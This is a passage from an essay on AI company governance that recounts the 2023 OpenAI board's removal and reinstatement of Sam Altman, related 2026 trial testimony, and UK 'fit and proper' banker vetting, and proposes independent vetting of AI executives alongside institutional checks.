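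Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati had heard from a colleague why Altman left an earlier job, and Sutskever had not checked her account with that colleague. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had learned no facts that changed his view. He also called the process that led to Altman's removal "rushed" and the board inexperienced.

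The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Some were loyal to Altman, and others were angry that the board would not explain itself. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Good Morning America reports that Altman was back as chief executive four days after his removal. Toner and McCauley left the board.

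Sutskever signed the letter too. He testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. He acknowledged that he had planned to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, which made the employees' threat credible whatever his intentions were.

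### The outside review and the 2026 trial

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion. They also found that it had removed Altman without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the decision resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about safety, finances or the pace of development.

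OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes. The committee was also in an awkward position because its members had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) reports that Murati also said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Toner cited no single cause but described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty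 and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them.

Altman disputed all this, testifying that he considers himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", that there had been misunderstandings, and that he had not tried to deceive the board. He criticised how the directors had handled his removal and called the episode an "incredible betrayal". According to The Mendocino Voice, when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman of lying or misleading them, Altman said he disagreed with them.

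Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits. The claims concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, so even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether Altman had deceived the board.

Four people who worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts under oath, which is stronger evidence than anonymous complaints. But their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and the outside directors relied partly on Sutskever. Murati now runs another AI company, Sutskever founded one, and Musk owns a competitor. The accusations concern honesty and management and do not establish that Altman has any malevolent trait.

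The old board needed evidence it had checked, a reply from Altman, and a successor the staff would accept, and a trait test would not have provided these. Secrecy made all three harder to get, but Sutskever believed openness would have ended the inquiry. Someone outside the company could have collected the evidence and heard Altman's side without depending on him.

### "Fit and proper" tests for bankers

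British financial regulators do something like this for senior bankers. The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that bankers had largely escaped personal responsibility for the failures behind the 2008 financial crisis. A bank needs approval from a regulator before someone can become its chief executive, chair or head of risk. The regulator judges whether the candidate is "fit and proper" on three criteria:

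- honesty, integrity and reputation
- competence and capability
- financial soundness

The bank first has to check the candidate's criminal record and get references covering the past six years of employment. Former employers must disclose any finding that the person was not fit and proper, and any disciplinary action for breaking the regulators' conduct rules. The bank also submits a statement of what the candidate will be responsible for, and the regulator may interview the candidate. After the appointment, the bank must reassess the person every year. None of this requires a personality test, though regulators can treat serious bullying or harassment as evidence that someone is unfit.

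Regulators can fine or ban a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer upgrade that locked many customers out of their accounts. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

The regulator formally refuses very few applications, probably well under 1%. But banks usually withdraw a candidate when the regulator signals doubts, so this figure understates how many people the regime keeps out.

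Regulators have sometimes made serious mistakes in approving people. Under an earlier version of the system, they let Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, become chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013, and Flowers later pleaded guilty to possessing illegal drugs.

Jes Staley's case shows how slowly regulators can act against someone already in charge. As chief executive of Barclays, Staley tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower in 2016. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 but did not find him unfit, and he kept his job. In 2023, after he had left, the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior posts for approving a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley challenged the ban, but a tribunal upheld it in 2025.

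### A version for AI executives

Vetting at AI companies could cover anyone who can approve the release of a frontier model, overrule a safety decision or direct the security team. It should also cover controlling shareholders, since a founder could otherwise resign as chief executive and keep giving orders through the board. British law already generally requires a person to get approval before acquiring 10% or more of a bank.

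The checks would concentrate on how the person has used power:

- whether they have misled directors, regulators or safety evaluators
- whether they have retaliated against people who raised concerns
- what former directors and senior colleagues report, including people bound by confidentiality agreements
- whether they have undisclosed financial interests
- whether they understand the risks they would be responsible for

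A questionnaire on malevolent traits would add little, because executives have a strong incentive to fake their answers. The assessors could conduct their own interviews with former colleagues, who may speak more freely to a regulator than to a company that still employs their friends. The assessors would tell the executive the substance of any allegation, the executive could answer it, and a tribunal would hear appeals.

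Neither the company nor a minister should run the vetting. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the danger of government control, since a government that could approve or reject chief executives would have great leverage over a company it was quarrelling with. An independent regulator with fixed terms and published criteria would be safer, though a determined government could still capture it. A country acting alone might also drive companies abroad, unless it applied the rule to every company that sells frontier models there.

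In a case like OpenAI's, a regulator could have investigated for months while Altman stayed in his post under closer supervision. If it had barred him, the bar would also have applied at Microsoft and any other frontier company. Employees could still have threatened to leave, but not to follow him to a competitor. If it had cleared him, the finding would have been more credible than a summary from his own company.

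### Character or institutions

In *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (IMD, 2023), the management professor Michael Watkins argues for examining the character of the people who run AI companies. He compares advanced AI to a weapon of mass destruction and notes that the US military assesses people who handle such weapons. Traits that help an ordinary technology company grow, such as overconfident risk-taking, could be catastrophic in an AI company. His illustrative test covers impulse control, mistrust, empathy and aggression, but also anxiety and mood disorders. One of its statements is "I worry a lot about making mistakes", a trait many people would welcome in someone who runs an AI company.

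Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, would rely on rules, independent oversight and liability rather than the character of chief executives. Freese argues that food safety does not depend on a chief executive's feelings about salmonella, and that a responsible leader of an AI company can leave, change their mind or give in to investors. Altman argued similarly at the trial, saying that OpenAI's founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions.

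Leaders who aren't malevolent can also make dangerous decisions. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, portrays Anthropic's Dario Amodei as believing he must build the equivalent of the atomic bomb before reckless people do. A sincere person could take great risks for that reason. Sutskever doubted that someone like a saint would end up in charge of AGI, and expected the choice to resemble one between politicians.

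Institutional checks reduce how much screening can add. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chief executive has a 2% chance of being malevolent, and that a malevolent one with unlimited control would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units, and screening that halved the chance would reduce it to 1. If divided power limited the harm to 20 units, the expected harm would be 0.4 units without screening and 0.2 with it. In this example, screening prevents five times as much expected harm when one person has unlimited control. Divided power would also limit the damage from leaders who are merely reckless or whom power corrupts later.

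Screening leaders is compatible with constraining them through rules if screening is part of the oversight and never a reason to reduce it. Directors, regulators and outside evaluators depend on what a company's leaders tell them, so a leader who lies can weaken every other safeguard. A leader's record of honesty towards overseers is therefore worth examining even under strict rules, and it is easier to document than callousness or sadism. The two approaches conflict when a leader's good reputation is used to justify giving them more control, or when a binding personality test replaces rules that would constrain anyone in the post.
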